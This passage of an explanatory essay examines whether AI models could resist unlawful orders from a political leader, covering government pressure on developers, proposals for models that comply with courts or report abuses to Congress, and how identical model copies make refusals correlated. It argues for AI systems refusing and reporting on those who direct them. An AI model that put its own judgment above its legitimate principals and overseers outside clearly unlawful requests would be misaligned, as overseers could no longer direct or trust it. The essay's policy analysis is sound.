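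A government can also put pressure on developers by keeping their products off the market. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its public release because of a cybersecurity flaw, and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The dispute had nothing to do with seizures of power.

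Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hall quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Hegseth's complaint resembles Adam White's objection to defiant civil servants, except that voters have even less control over a private company. A government that loses such an argument can look for another supplier, or download and retrain a model with published weights.

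Congress could make refusal harder to remove. O'Keefe and colleagues propose research on whether Congress should attach conditions to the government's purchases of AI, and whether engineers could design systems to comply with court orders automatically or report abuses to Congress. A president who controls the systems might still find ways to switch these features off.

### The same answer from every copy

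Even if an AI model refused unlawful orders as often as people do, it could provide much less protection against them. Suppose an order needs ten approvals, and people comply 42% of the time, as in the die-roll task. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten approve is 0.42¹⁰, or about 0.02%. Now suppose ten copies of one model replace them. If the model also complies with 42% of such orders, but every copy gives the same answer to the same order, the chance that all ten approve is 42%.

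Real differences would be smaller, because officials do not decide independently. Copies of a model also do not always agree, and Köbis and colleagues gave the models each instruction several times because the answers could vary. An agency could also get more varied answers by using models from several developers, unless the leader chose them all for obedience.

Uniformity can also work against the leader. If every copy of a model refuses, he cannot find a more willing one, whereas Emil Bove was able to find a prosecutor to sign the request in the Adams case. He would have to reword the order, change the model or bring back human staff. The *PowerBench* results varied widely between models, which suggests that he could find a more compliant one fairly easily.

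The leader would also risk little by trying every unlawful order he had in mind. A model cannot resign, and its refusal may remain private unless someone has designed it to report abuses.

However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may create more of a record than delegating to humans. A stored instruction could show a court exactly what the leader asked for, provided someone outside his control can obtain it.
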